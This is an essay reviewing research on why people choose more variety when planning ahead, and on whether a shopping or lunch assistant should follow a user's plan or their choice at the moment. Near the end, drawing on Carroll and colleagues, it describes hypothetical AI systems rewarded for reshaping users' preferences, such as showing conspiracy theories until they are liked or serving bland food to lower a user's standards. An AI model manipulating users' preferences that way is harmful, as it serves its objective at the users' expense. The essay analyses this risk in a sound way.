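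The second experiment used three gambles that differed in the chance of winning and in expected value (the average payout over many plays). People who chose several gambles at once took far more of those with a low expected value than people who chose one at a time, and they rated their enjoyment lower. This is a stronger test because a gamble's expected value doesn't depend on a person's mood or on whether they have just played it. Some people may accept a lower average payout for a better chance of winning something, but those who chose one at a time could make the same trade.

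Read and colleagues conclude that choosing in advance often leads to worse outcomes. The gambles suggest that people sometimes choose a mix when doing so costs them money. It is less clear whether people mix yoghurts for the same reason, because they do tire of food.

### Do people foresee how much they will tire?

Kahneman and Snell (1992) ran the week-long study that Redden describes, in which people came to like a yoghurt they had expected to tire of. According to Read and Loewenstein, participants also heard the same piece of music with the yoghurt each day. Their liking for the music fell over the week, but by less than they had predicted on the first day.

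Read and Loewenstein suggest that participants may have imagined the servings as closer together than they were. But the yoghurt was unfamiliar, so participants may have failed to foresee that they would come to like it more. That mistake would not lead anyone to order too much variety among snacks they already know. The music result is more relevant, because liking did fall and people overestimated the drop.

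In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) varied the time between servings. In the first experiment, 106 people picked their three favourite songs from a list of 21. They then heard either their top song nine times or a shuffled playlist of all three, with or without a one-minute break between plays. Afterwards they rated the whole session from 1 to 9.

| | Favourite song only | Three songs, shuffled |
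|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 4.65 | 7.44 |
| One-minute breaks | 6.21 | 4.33 |

People enjoyed the playlist 2.8 points more than the repeated favourite when there were no breaks, but enjoyed the repeated favourite 1.9 points more when there were breaks. Ratings after each play fit this pattern, since enjoyment of the repeated song clearly fell without breaks but did not reliably fall with them.

Satiation explains only part of these results. Breaks should raise the repeated song's score, and they did, but they also lowered the playlist's score by 3.1 points. Perhaps people disliked waiting, but that should have hurt the repeated song too. If the favourite was worth 6.21 per play with breaks, the other two songs would have to be worth about 3.4 each to bring the playlist down to 4.33. That seems very low for songs people had just picked as their second and third favourites out of 21. I trust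 the direction of the effect on the repeated song more than the size of the reversal.

The second experiment tested planning. Seventy students heard a short fragment of each of nine classical pieces, then filled a ten-piece playlist from those nine. Some chose all ten in advance and others chose each piece just before hearing it. The researchers told the students whether the music would run continuously or with two-minute breaks.

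| | Chose in advance | Chose before each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Different pieces, no breaks | 7.22 | 7.61 |
| Different pieces, two-minute breaks | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| Enjoyment (−4 to +4), no breaks | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| Enjoyment (−4 to +4), two-minute breaks | 0.06 | 1.71 |

Students who chose in advance planned the same variety with or without breaks, but those who chose as they went wanted almost two fewer different pieces when they had breaks. Time contraction predicts this, because a plan that ignores the breaks suits continuous listening and includes too much variety only when people have time to recover.

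The ratings are the most direct evidence that such plans reduce enjoyment, but the drop looks too large to come from the extra variety alone. With breaks, students who chose in advance heard about 1.5 more different pieces than those who chose as they went, and rated the music 1.65 points lower. If the rating is roughly an average over ten plays and the extra pieces were the only difference, each would have to be 11 points less enjoyable than the piece it replaced, on a scale that spans 8. Students who chose as they went could also learn which pieces they liked, but that should have helped them without breaks too, and it didn't. With fewer than 20 students per group, chance may have exaggerated the difference.

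A third experiment gave a similar but weaker result. In it, 138 students filled the 16 places in a slideshow from 12 beach photographs, with gaps of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. Advance planners again chose the same variety at every gap, while the others chose less as the gaps grew. *Is variety the spice of life?* concludes that a very short gap is enough to cause the bias. But planners reliably chose more variety than the others only at 90 seconds, and the evidence that the difference depended on the gap was marginal (p = 0.098).

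These results seem to conflict with those of Read and colleagues, whose listeners planned too much variety even though they heard their tracks one after the other. The number of plays may explain the conflict, since hearing a track twice in a row may not tire listeners much, but hearing it ten times probably would.

O'Brien (2019) found a similar error with richer experiences in *Enjoy It Again*. People visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating it, while others repeated it. The predictions were too low, even when enjoyment declined. The error was larger for complex experiences, where people could still discover things they had missed, so it probably matters more for films than for yoghurt.

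People can also expect too little satiation. In *Slow Down!* (2013), Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein let people set their own pace with a favourite snack or a video game. They went too fast and enjoyed themselves less than people assigned a slower schedule. The cause seems to be the same neglect of time. Someone who ignores intervals will plan too much variety for snacks a week apart and leave too little time between chocolates in one evening. A learner therefore can't correct everyone's forecasts in the same direction.

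### What a mixed stock is worth

Even someone who forecasts satiation perfectly may not know what they will feel like eating. Suppose a person is buying yoghurt for the next three days, one pot a day, and can choose between two kinds, A and B. They never tire of either. Each morning they want A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, regardless of what they wanted the day before. They could buy three pots of A (AAA) or two of A and one of B (AAB), and eat the pots in any order.

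| Mornings on which they want A | Probability | Wishes AAA satisfies | Wishes AAB satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.10 | 2.41 |

AAB does worse than AAA only if the person wants A on all three mornings, which happens about a third of the time. But if they must decide in advance to eat A on the first two mornings and B on the third, AAB satisfies only 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 wishes on average, and AAA is better. The pot of B is worth buying only if the person can save it for a morning when they want it.

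A person who instead buys one yoghurt each morning satisfies all three wishes and ends up with both kinds 63% of the time. A sensible person who stocks up for three days buys both kinds every time. An experimenter comparing the two would find more variety in the advance choices, although neither person has made a mistake.

Fox, Norman and Semple (2014), in *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products*, turn this idea into a general model. (Edward Fox is not the Fox who studied menu headings.) On each occasion, the person weighs how much they would enjoy each item now against the value of the stock it would leave. With the Gumbel noise behind the logit rule, the value of a stock of n items works out as

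V = Σⱼ nⱼuⱼ + log(n! / Πⱼ nⱼ!)

plus a constant that is the same for every stock of that size. Here nⱼ is the number of units of item j and uⱼ is its average utility. The first term adds up how much the person likes the items. The second is the logarithm of the number of orders in which they could eat them, so it rewards variety.

AAA allows only one order, which adds nothing. AAB allows three, which adds log 3, or about 1.10. AAB is the better stock if the person prefers A to B by less than 1.10 points. Wanting A 70% of the time corresponds to a preference of 0.85 points, so AAB is better by 0.25 points.

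Maya prefers A by 2 points, so she should buy AAA if she eats one pot a week and recovers from satiation between pots. One pot of B becomes worth including when log n exceeds 2, which first happens at eight pots. Larger orders should therefore contain more of the less-liked flavours even if nobody is satiated. This fits Simonson and Winer's supermarket data.

Edward Fox and colleagues object to the classic experiments on this basis. Students had to commit to a particular snack for each date, whereas most shoppers fill a cupboard and decide later what to eat. The experiments removed the flexibility that makes a mixed stock valuable, so they can't show that mixed shopping baskets are a mistake.

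However, the objection does not justify the students' own choices. Once the order is fixed, day-to-day changes in mood are no reason for someone with a clear favourite to include anything else. The students may have applied a habit that works well for stocking a cupboard to filling in a form, where it doesn't.

In *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, Fox and Semple (2024) tested the theory with a large choice experiment, two smaller experiments that followed people over time, and records of yoghurt purchases. They report that both the sets people chose and the way they consumed them fit a model of uncertain future preferences, and that the consumption choices do not fit variety-seeking or diversification bias.

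Their theory predicts that people who eat more slowly will buy more variety, and the yoghurt records support this. If the person in the example will eat only one of the three pots before the others expire, AAA includes what they want 70% of the time, while AAB always does. Satiation implies the opposite, because slow eaters have more time to recover between pots and so need less variety.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that hedging matters in supermarkets. People who eat yoghurt slowly may also care less about which flavour they get, and people with weak preferences tend to mix flavours more anyway.

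### Noise that looks like a taste for variety

A varied order might reflect neither a forecast nor a hedge. Salisbury and Feinberg (2008), in *Future Preference Uncertainty and Diversification*, propose that choices for the future are simply more random. The logit rule can represent this with a scale parameter τ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

A larger τ brings the choice closer to a coin toss. If Maya prefers A by 2 points and τ = 1, she picks A 88% of the time, and three independent choices include both yoghurts 32% of the time. If τ doubles and her liking for the yoghurts stays the same, she picks A 73% of the time, and three choices include both 59% of the time.

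Salisbury and Feinberg simulated this process for snacks. The size of the effect depended strongly on how much people preferred some brands to others, how uncertain they were about each brand, and how much the randomness grew for future choices. Differences in taste between people had no such influence. *New model explains why we overestimate our future choices* (2008) reports that the researchers also compared the simulations with data from undergraduates. The simulated effects were consistent in size with those in earlier studies that had attributed the extra variety to shifts in preference.

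A rough calculation shows how much noise it would take to explain the extra variety in the snack experiment. Suppose every student has one favourite and likes the other five snacks equally. In Read and Loewenstein's standard groups, 7% of weekly choosers and 45% of advance choosers picked three different snacks. For noise alone to explain this difference, the chance of picking the favourite would have to fall from about 81% to 40%, which means multiplying τ by 2.5. But advance choosers picked their first snack for the same day, so only their other two choices should be noisier, and τ would then have to grow more than fourfold. Noise could plausibly explain some of the extra variety, but it seems less likely to explain all of it.

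Salisbury and Feinberg followed up with an experiment in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research*. They concluded that choices for the future may be more random, and that adding variety-seeking to their models explained nothing more. Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009) replied in *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment* that the data do not establish this interpretation.

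They reply, in part, that uncertainty and noise are different. Most people are very uncertain how a fair coin will land, but they consistently give heads a probability of one half. Similarly, the person who buys AAB is uncertain about each morning's mood but would buy AAB every time. Someone whose choices are noisy might ask for AAA today and ABB tomorrow. Asking people to complete the same order form twice, some time apart, would help distinguish these two kinds of buyer.

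Hutchinson and colleagues also show that choices alone can't reveal what τ represents, because only (u_A − u_B)/τ affects the probabilities. Doubling the noise around a 2-point preference has the same effect as shrinking the preference to 1 point with the noise unchanged. The preference could shrink because people discount future enjoyment and so value both yoghurts less when they are a week away. Halving their value in a week would be an enormous discount, but Hutchinson and colleagues note that studies with short delays often imply very high discount rates.

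Ratings could separate the two explanations. If future judgements are noisier, ratings should be more spread out for products people will get later, whereas discounting should leave the spread unchanged. Hutchinson and colleagues compared the spreads in 16 conditions from four earlier papers. Salisbury and Feinberg's estimate implied that the standard deviation should be about twice as large for later products, but the ratio of later to earlier averaged 0.99 and was above 1 in only seven conditions.

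Doubling is too much to expect, though, because these ratings came from different people, and part of the spread reflects lasting differences in their tastes. If noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in immediate ratings, doubling its standard deviation would raise the total standard deviation by only 26%. Even so, the average ratio of 0.99 is no evidence of an increase.

Some choices also shifted in the opposite direction to what the noise account predicts. In one of the earlier experiments, people chose between two brands of crisps, which they would receive either that day or at the end of the semester. The more popular brand's share rose from 63% to 76% with the longer delay, although greater noise should have brought it closer to 50%. The difference could be chance (p < 0.10). Hutchinson and colleagues favour a model in which people discount some features of a product more than others,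 so a delay can strengthen a preference as well as weaken it.

In *Rejoinder—Temporal Stochastic Inflation in Choice-Based Research*, Salisbury and Feinberg accept that their results could reflect noise, a systematic change in how people value the options, or both. They also note that their experiment differed from the studies in the reanalysis, including in whether people consumed what they chose. Their own meta-analysis of the same 16 conditions and two others was consistent with their original findings. The cause of the larger τ therefore remains unsettled, and a learner that estimates a larger τ from advance orders shouldn't treat it as a measure of how uncertain the person feels.

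### Testing the explanations against each other

The explanations make different predictions about someone who clearly prefers A, knows both products well and is ordering three pots:

| Situation | Expects too much satiation | Hedges against changing moods | Chooses more randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must fix the order, with a week between pots | A, B, A | A, A, A | A, A, B at least as often as A, B, A |
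| Can eat the pots in any order | Includes B | Includes B if the preference for A is weak | Includes B by chance |
| Completes the same form twice | Same answer | Same answer | Often a different answer |

Read and Loewenstein's snack sequences fit the first column best. People who picked two kinds of snack in advance mostly put the odd one in the middle, while people who chose week by week did not. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that this pattern is hard to explain by noise. Noise should be no greater for the second week than for the third, so people should be at least as likely to stay with their favourite in the second week as in the third.

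Salisbury and Feinberg found that variety-seeking added nothing to their models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They measured variety-seeking with a single parameter for the net effect of the previous choice. As Hutchinson and colleagues note, such a parameter mixes inertia with variety-seeking, so the two can cancel out. A more direct test would be to check how often Salisbury and Feinberg's participants put the snack that differed from the others in the middle.

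Choosing variety to hedge against future moods doesn't work when the order is fixed. In the three-day example, committing to A, A, B satisfies fewer wishes on average than A, A, A and raises the chance of satisfying none from 2.7% to 6.3%. Read and Loewenstein's tasting test doesn't seem to address this kind of hedging, because people can't learn from tasting a snack what they'll be in the mood for next week.

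A fixed mixture can protect against a different uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person will like only A on all three days and a 30% chance that they will like only B. AAA then gives them a snack they like on all three days or on none, while AAB guarantees at least one. A cautious person might accept fewer liked snacks on average in return for that guarantee. Tasting the snacks should reduce this uncertainty, yet students who tasted every snack chose as much variety as those who didn't.

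Together, the fixed order and the tasting test make hedging an unlikely explanation for most of the variety in that experiment. Neither rules out a mood that lasts for weeks, such as a craving for salty food that tasting today would not reveal. Students could also have regained some flexibility by saving a snack for another day.

Later regret is weaker evidence than the order of the snacks. Most of Read and Loewenstein's students who wanted to change their plans wanted less variety, which is consistent with overestimating satiation. But noise in their choices could produce the same regrets, because someone who prefers A but picked B by chance will usually want A when the day comes. A reasonable hedge against an unfamiliar product could also produce them, because a person who tries A and loves it no longer needs the B they bought as a backup.

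### When it is an error, a hedge or an artefact

The case for calling the extra variety a mistake is strongest when people fix the order, know the products, have a clear favourite and leave enough time between servings for satiation to wear off. Maya's order of A, B, A for three Mondays meets all four conditions. Choosing B loses her about 2 points out of 30, unless she wants it for some other reason, such as the memories or a limit on how much A she eats. If she ate the three pots on consecutive days, the same order would be her best plan.

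Extra variety is a reasonable hedge when people can decide later which item to eat and that flexibility is worth more than the favourite they give up. This is more likely when their preference is weak or their stock is large. Someone unsure whether they will like a new product also has reason to mix, even if the order of eating is fixed. The gain can be small. With eight weekly pots, replacing one A with a B improves Maya's stock by only 0.08 points, and with seven it makes the stock slightly worse.

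The extra variety is an artefact if it comes from the way people chose and would disappear under another procedure or on a second attempt. Random choices can produce this kind of variety, as can menus that offer more ways to choose a mixture. People can still end up with the wrong yoghurt, but their choices are not evidence of a wish for variety that a learner should try to satisfy.

One order can also combine all three causes. A household might add one pot of B to a large stock for good reason, a second because it overestimates how soon it will tire of A, and a third by accident. The receipt would show three pots of B whatever the causes, so a learner would need to know at least whether the household had assigned the pots to particular days and whether it would order the same again.

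## Should a system follow the plan or the choice made at the moment?

On Sunday, Maya asks an assistant to order five different lunches for the week. She has noodle soup, her favourite, on Monday. On Tuesday she asks for soup again instead of the curry she ordered, and she does the same every day until Friday. Read and Loewenstein's snack experiment suggests that such changes of mind are fairly common when people plan for variety. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her Sunday order or her daily requests.

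Say the soup is worth 9 points of enjoyment to her on Monday and 8 on each later day, and the other four lunches are worth 7 each. Five different lunches then give her 37 points, and five soups give her 41. She ordered the mixture because she expected to tire of soup so much that it would be worth only 6 points a day after Monday, for a total of 33.

The assistant could aim for at least four things: her plan, her choice at the moment, her enjoyment as she experiences it, and her memory of the whole week.

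The best argument for the plan is that Maya considers the whole week only when she is planning it. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) found that people choosing between explicit sequences do not value a sequence as the sum of its parts. If Maya values a varied week at an extra 6 points, the mixture is worth 43, more than the soups. She could easily overlook those 6 points on Wednesday, when she is choosing only one lunch.

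Suppose someone plans her lunches on Sunday, then asks for something different later in the week. Her later choice reflects things she could not know on Sunday, such as how hungry she is and how tired of soup she has become. She also has to eat the lunch, so an assistant needs a good reason to refuse her request.

Maya is partly trying to predict how much she will enjoy lunch, both when she plans it and when she chooses it, so ratings taken while she eats can show that either prediction was wrong. But a rating of how lunch tastes leaves out other things she may care about, such as her health.

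One reason to favor the remembered whole is that Maya's memory will outlast the lunch, and she will use it to decide what to order next. But memory is selective. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, and found that length had little effect on how people rated the clips overall afterwards. A system that aimed only for good memories might therefore rate one good week about the same as four.

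### When choices at the moment mislead

Choices at the moment are least reliable when an option is pleasant now but has drawbacks later. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) call such options "vices" and call options with a small immediate drawback and a large later reward "virtues". They ran two experiments in which people made real choices, one with highbrow and lowbrow films and the other with prize-draw and instant-win lottery tickets. People who chose several items at once picked more virtues, and a more even mix of virtues and vices, than people who chose one at a time.

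The researchers predicted that people would choose more virtues, such as highbrow films, when planning ahead because of hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. They predicted a more even mix because people tend to diversify. But diversifying can also raise the share of virtues. Someone who picks a lowbrow film 80% of the time when choosing for tonight, but plans half of each, goes from 20% highbrow films to 50% without any thought for the long term. The order of the films in the plan can help separate the two causes. An impatient person would schedule the lowbrow film for tonight and the highbrow one for later, while someone who just wants a mixture could start with either.

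It is also debatable whether a lowbrow film is a vice. *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004) includes an email from Hunt Stilwell, who objected that highbrow and lowbrow films hardly differ in their drawbacks, except perhaps in wasted time. A person who plans to watch *Schindler's List* and puts on *The Mask* may simply be tired.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) found a similar conflict in four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. The 4,474 customers could keep three films at home for as long as they liked, so they chose films in advance but decided at home which to watch first. The researchers scored films by how much volunteers felt they should watch them and how much they wanted to. The same customer kept "should" films, such as documentaries, for longer than "want" films, such as action films. Customers were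 also more likely to return the second of two rented films before the first if the first was more of a "should" film. This second effect was small, a 1.3% increase from a baseline of 12%.

As customers gained experience, the difference in how long they kept the films shrank. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had been procrastinating and learned to do so less, since they would have had no reason to change a sensible habit. But customers may instead have learned to stop ordering documentaries they never felt like watching. An assistant would need to know which, because it could help someone who still wants to watch documentaries get round to it, but should stop suggesting them to someone who has given up on them.

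*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why a platform may be unable to detect from behaviour that a user's plan conflicts with their choice in the moment. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person watches a series of videos under the influence of an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". While system 2 is interested, each video is worth v̄ on average, and watching it costs W, the value of doing something else. After each video, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the person gains nothing more but keeps watching with probability p after each video, because system 1 wants another. The expected number of videos, T, and the expected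 net benefit, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the person stays away entirely if S would be negative.

With v̄ = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.75 and p = 0, the person watches four videos on average and gains 2 points. If better videos raise q to 0.8, they watch five and gain 2.5. If more compulsive videos instead raise p to 0.5, they also watch five but gain only 1. A platform that measures only viewing time would see the same improvement in both cases. When p reaches two-thirds, the person watches six videos and gains nothing, and at any higher p they quit the platform.

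Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a version with satiation, in which each video is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The person behaves in much the same way. People can therefore keep consuming something they are tired of, so a learner shouldn't take continued consumption as proof that satiation hasn't set in.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that the plan is better than the choice made at the moment, because it treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. But people can also regret choosing virtue over vice, such as work over pleasure, and Keinan and Kivetz report in *Repenting Hyperopia* that this regret grows over time. Someone who stuck to salads all week might be pleased on Friday but wish a year later that they had ordered the dumplings.

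### Groceries ordered a week ahead

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, measured how often people depart from a food plan when they are free to do so. They offered free home delivery to shoppers at a small grocery shop in Chicago (218 people) and a supermarket in Los Angeles (171 people), both in low-income areas. The shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment. Each filled a $10 basket for delivery a week later, choosing from ten fruits and vegetables and ten sweets and salty snacks, all priced at a dollar each.

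When the basket arrived, the delivery person unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges. In Los Angeles people could choose from all 20 foods, and in Chicago from four that the researchers had picked to suit each person's tastes. About 38% of people in each city exchanged something at this first delivery, and only one person used all four exchanges. Half of the Los Angeles group had a second delivery with the same offer. People changed the basket at 203 of all 474 deliveries (43%), and 46% of people did so at least once.

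Of the 203 changed baskets, 112 had a different balance between the two food groups than planned, and 96 of those had less fruit and vegetables. Averaged over all deliveries, the change was small, at about 0.2 fewer fruits and vegetables per ten foods and 59 more calories per basket.

Random exchanges would not explain this shift. The planned baskets in Chicago contained 5.4 fruits and vegetables on average, and half of the foods offered at the door were fruits or vegetables, so a random exchange would have removed only about 0.04 fruits or vegetables on average. The changed baskets there lost nearly 0.6 each. In the other 91 changed baskets, the balance stayed the same, for example because someone swapped one fruit for another. Temptation by unhealthy food is a less obvious explanation for those changes.

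Before a later delivery, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to be able to make exchanges again or commit to their order. In Chicago, 33% chose to commit, while in Los Angeles, 78% did so at least once. The researchers asked people in Chicago by phone a few days before delivery, but asked people in Los Angeles just after they placed their order, and with clearer wording.

In both cities, people who had made exchanges at the first delivery were less likely to commit later. In Chicago, 22% of them committed, compared with 40% of those who had made no exchanges. In Los Angeles, the figures were 59% and 90%. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the greatest self-control problems may be the least aware of them.

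That is possible, but people who had made exchanges may have valued the option because they had used it, while those who had changed nothing lost little by giving it up. An assistant therefore shouldn't take a refusal to commit as a sign of poor self-awareness. The offer to commit had no clear effect on how much fruit and vegetables people ended up with.

The researchers then tried to work out whether the exchanges had made people better off. They estimated how much each person valued features such as fat content, or being a fruit or vegetable, once from the planned basket and once from the final one. The median change in a basket's value was a 4.4% loss using the values from the planned baskets and a 5.5% gain using those from the final baskets. This is unsurprising, because a set of choices tends to look better when judged by the values estimated from it.

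For a more neutral standard, they re-estimated the values using only the foods each person never exchanged, those chosen both times or left out both times. By this measure, the changes made people worse off in 102 cases and better off in 101. If the measure is sound, always holding people to their plans would be no better than always letting them change their minds. But very noisy estimates would also produce an even split, and these estimates came from single orders of about ten foods.

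By the neutral measure, holding only those 102 people to their plans would help all of them. That is true by construction, and a real system would have to identify such people in advance. In Los Angeles, 82% of the people who made exchanges at the first delivery also made them at the second, as did 57% of those who had made none at the first. Past exchanges are therefore only a rough guide to who will want to make them next week, let alone who will benefit.

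These results concern healthiness more than variety. The median planned basket already held ten different foods, and people could eat them in any order, so a mixture made sense for the same reason as a mixed stock of yoghurt. Sadoff and colleagues add that some people may have thought they had to pick their ten favourite foods. They compare planned and final baskets by food group and nutrient rather than by the number of different foods, so if someone swapped a planned apple for a second bag of crisps, the comparison would show the drop in fruit but not the drop in variety. Their method of valuing baskets also cannot represent a taste for diversity.

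### Enjoying one sequence and remembering another

Variety can also affect how people remember an experience. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched to songs they liked less, even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. The less-liked songs did not make the favourites sound better by contrast, but in retrospect people rated varied sequences that included less-liked songs more favourably.

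If lunches work the same way, Maya would enjoy the soups more on each day but might remember the mixed week more fondly. Whether her order was a mistake would then depend on whether she wanted to enjoy her lunches or have a week worth remembering. Probably few people care how they will remember a Tuesday lunch, but many would accept a slightly worse meal on holiday for the sake of the memory.

Brown and Feinberg reanalyzed one of these experiments, and their results also showed that people picked worse songs from a larger set. They suggest that the memory may have some basis in the experience itself. The 59 participants rated each song after hearing it. When they picked the best song available, their average rating was 82.2 out of 100 with the set of six and 81.4 with the set of three. When they picked the second-best song, the averages were 68.3 and 63.9.

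People rated only the songs they picked, which can distort comparisons between the larger and smaller sets. After correcting for this statistically, Brown and Feinberg estimate that a given song was worth about 12 points more when it came from the larger set. They propose that people remember variety fondly because it made each chosen song more enjoyable.

This explanation is speculative. The reanalysis did not measure memory, and "variety" here means the number of songs on offer, not the number people heard. The 12-point estimate also depends heavily on the correction, because the uncorrected differences are much smaller and could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, though, Maya might get some of the benefit from a long menu even if she picks soup every day.

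In the same data, the more often people had heard a song, the more likely they were to pick it again, even though their ratings of it began to fall after about the second hearing. Some of this repetition probably reflects lasting taste, because people hear their favourites most and can still enjoy a fading favourite more than a song they dislike. But a system would be wrong to treat each repeat as a sign of growing enjoyment.

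### When the preferences themselves change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a system should aim for when people's preferences change, including when the system itself changes them. In the paper, R_θ is how a person in state of mind θ values an outcome, where θ covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of the same lunch can then depend on whether the system uses Maya's state of mind on Sunday (θ₀), on day t (θₜ) or at the end of the week (θ_H).

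They compare eight objectives, four of which roughly match the targets for Maya's lunches:

| Target | Closest objective | How it values Wednesday's lunch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Initial reward, Σ R_θ₀ | By Sunday's preferences | Locks in old wishes |
| Choice at the moment | Myopic reward, R_θₜ for one step | By Wednesday's preferences, ignoring later days | Misses delayed harm |
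| Experienced enjoyment | Real-time reward, Σ R_θₜ | By Wednesday's preferences, as part of the week's total | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Remembered whole | Final reward, Σ R_θ_H | By her preferences at the end of the week | Rewards shaping her final opinion |

The matches are approximate. Final reward adds up every lunch, for example, while people tend to neglect duration when they remember an experience. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, but a click records a choice rather than enjoyment.

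One of their examples shows how real-time reward can go wrong. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one scores −100. It also turns him into someone who likes them, so each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total will show him conspiracy theories every time, although he did not want them at the start.

A lunch assistant could have a similar incentive. Suppose a week of bland food made each of Maya's five lunches 2 points worse but lowered her standards, so that every later lunch seemed 1 point better. The assistant would lose 10 points in the first week and gain 5 in each week after that. It would not serve the bland food if it planned only one week ahead, but it would if it planned a year ahead. Planning only one lunch ahead is also risky, because the assistant might serve soup until she was sick of it.

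Following the plan avoids some of these problems but creates others. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept serving that ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. The strictest one allows a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard.

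Ordinary satiation need not cause this kind of conflict. On Sunday, Maya can accept that soup is worth less the day after she has had some, and her only mistake is overestimating the drop. In the satiation model, only her satiation stock differs between the two days. Sunday's Maya and Wednesday's Maya would therefore agree on the value of every lunch if they had the same information, and ratings could settle the dispute.

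In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. She may have all the relevant facts both times but want different things.

### A test for disagreements

The test is therefore whether Maya would have made the same plan on Sunday if she had known what she knows on Wednesday. If she would have ordered soup, the assistant should bring soup. If she would still have ordered the mixture, she may have had a reason for it that she is overlooking at lunchtime.

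The assistant can get some evidence by showing her the week's ratings before she orders again. If she sees that soup scored 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8 and orders more of it, she probably mispredicted her satiation. If she orders five different lunches again, she may have another goal or may be filling in the form out of habit, so the assistant should ask why.

| Cause | Typical changes to the plan | Next order, after seeing the ratings | What to follow |
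|---|---|---|---|
| Mispredicted satiation | Towards the favourite, healthy or not | Less varied | The choice at the moment |
| Loss of self-control | Towards things she enjoys now and regrets later | As virtuous as before | The plan, if she still endorses it |
| New information | In whatever direction the news points | Changes if the news still applies | The choice at the moment |
| Standing goal | Away from the goal, one lunch at a time | Still meets the goal | The goal, with flexible details |

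The direction of the changes is most useful when an option is clearly a vice or a virtue. If Maya plans salads every Sunday and keeps replacing them with fried chicken, but never does the reverse, weak self-control is a plausible explanation. If she replaces fried chicken with salad just as often, her moods or noise in her choices are more likely explanations. A change from curry to soup is little evidence of a self-control problem or its absence, because neither dish is clearly more indulgent.

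Regret can also help identify a loss of self-control, but the assistant should ask about it more than once, since Keinan and Kivetz's results suggest that the answer may change over time. Enjoyment ratings aren't enough on their own, because a user may well enjoy fried chicken even when choosing it was a lapse in self-control.

New information is anything relevant that Maya learns after she orders, such as that the curry is too salty or that a colleague has invited her out. Sadoff and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind for the grocery exchanges. Changes in hunger, the number of children present and the household's remaining food benefits did not reliably predict exchanges, which makes those explanations less likely, but an assistant would often have to ask about others.

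A standing goal applies to the week rather than to any single lunch, so it usually leaves room for exceptions. If Maya wants at least four different lunches a week, she can have a second soup on Tuesday and still meet the goal, but a third soup on Wednesday would break it. The assistant could then bring any lunch that still lets her meet the goal, even if she had planned a different one for that day. If the third soup would gain her 1 point, she should have it if the goal is worth only half a point to her, but not if the goal is worth 6.

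These causes can occur together. Maya might overestimate how soon she will tire of soup, want a varied diet and give in to fried chicken on Friday. The assistant should then judge each change separately instead of deciding once whether to trust her plans.

The test also fails to give an answer when Maya knows the same facts on both days and still wants different things. For a bowl of soup, the assistant can reasonably follow her current request, since she can easily change her mind again next week. Alice's case is harder because she asked in advance for the assistant to refuse such requests. If the assistant had spent the week talking her out of her health concerns, her new request would also be weaker evidence of what she wants.

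## How should an assistant plan a user's consumption ahead of time?

Many households already use shopping assistants for what Maya asked of hers on Sunday. Clementine, from the grocery-delivery company Instacart, turns a request such as "I need a week of budget-friendly kid lunches" into a basket ready to buy. According to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026), it learns from customers' stated preferences and past purchases, and it can rebuild a basket of their usual items. Gopuff, another delivery company, has an assistant that predicts a customer's next order, according to PYMNTS's *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026). Uber Eats has one that fills a basket from a photographed list or recipe, as described in Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026).

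General-purpose chatbots can do the shopping too. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, found that both chatbots put together a good Instacart order but differed at checkout. Grumiaux (2026), in *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, had ChatGPT fill a French supermarket basket, which it did without a mistake, but questioned whether the time saved was worth the preparation, permissions and usage allowance required. Filling a basket correctly is therefore becoming routine, but it is harder to decide how much of the basket should be the user's favourite.

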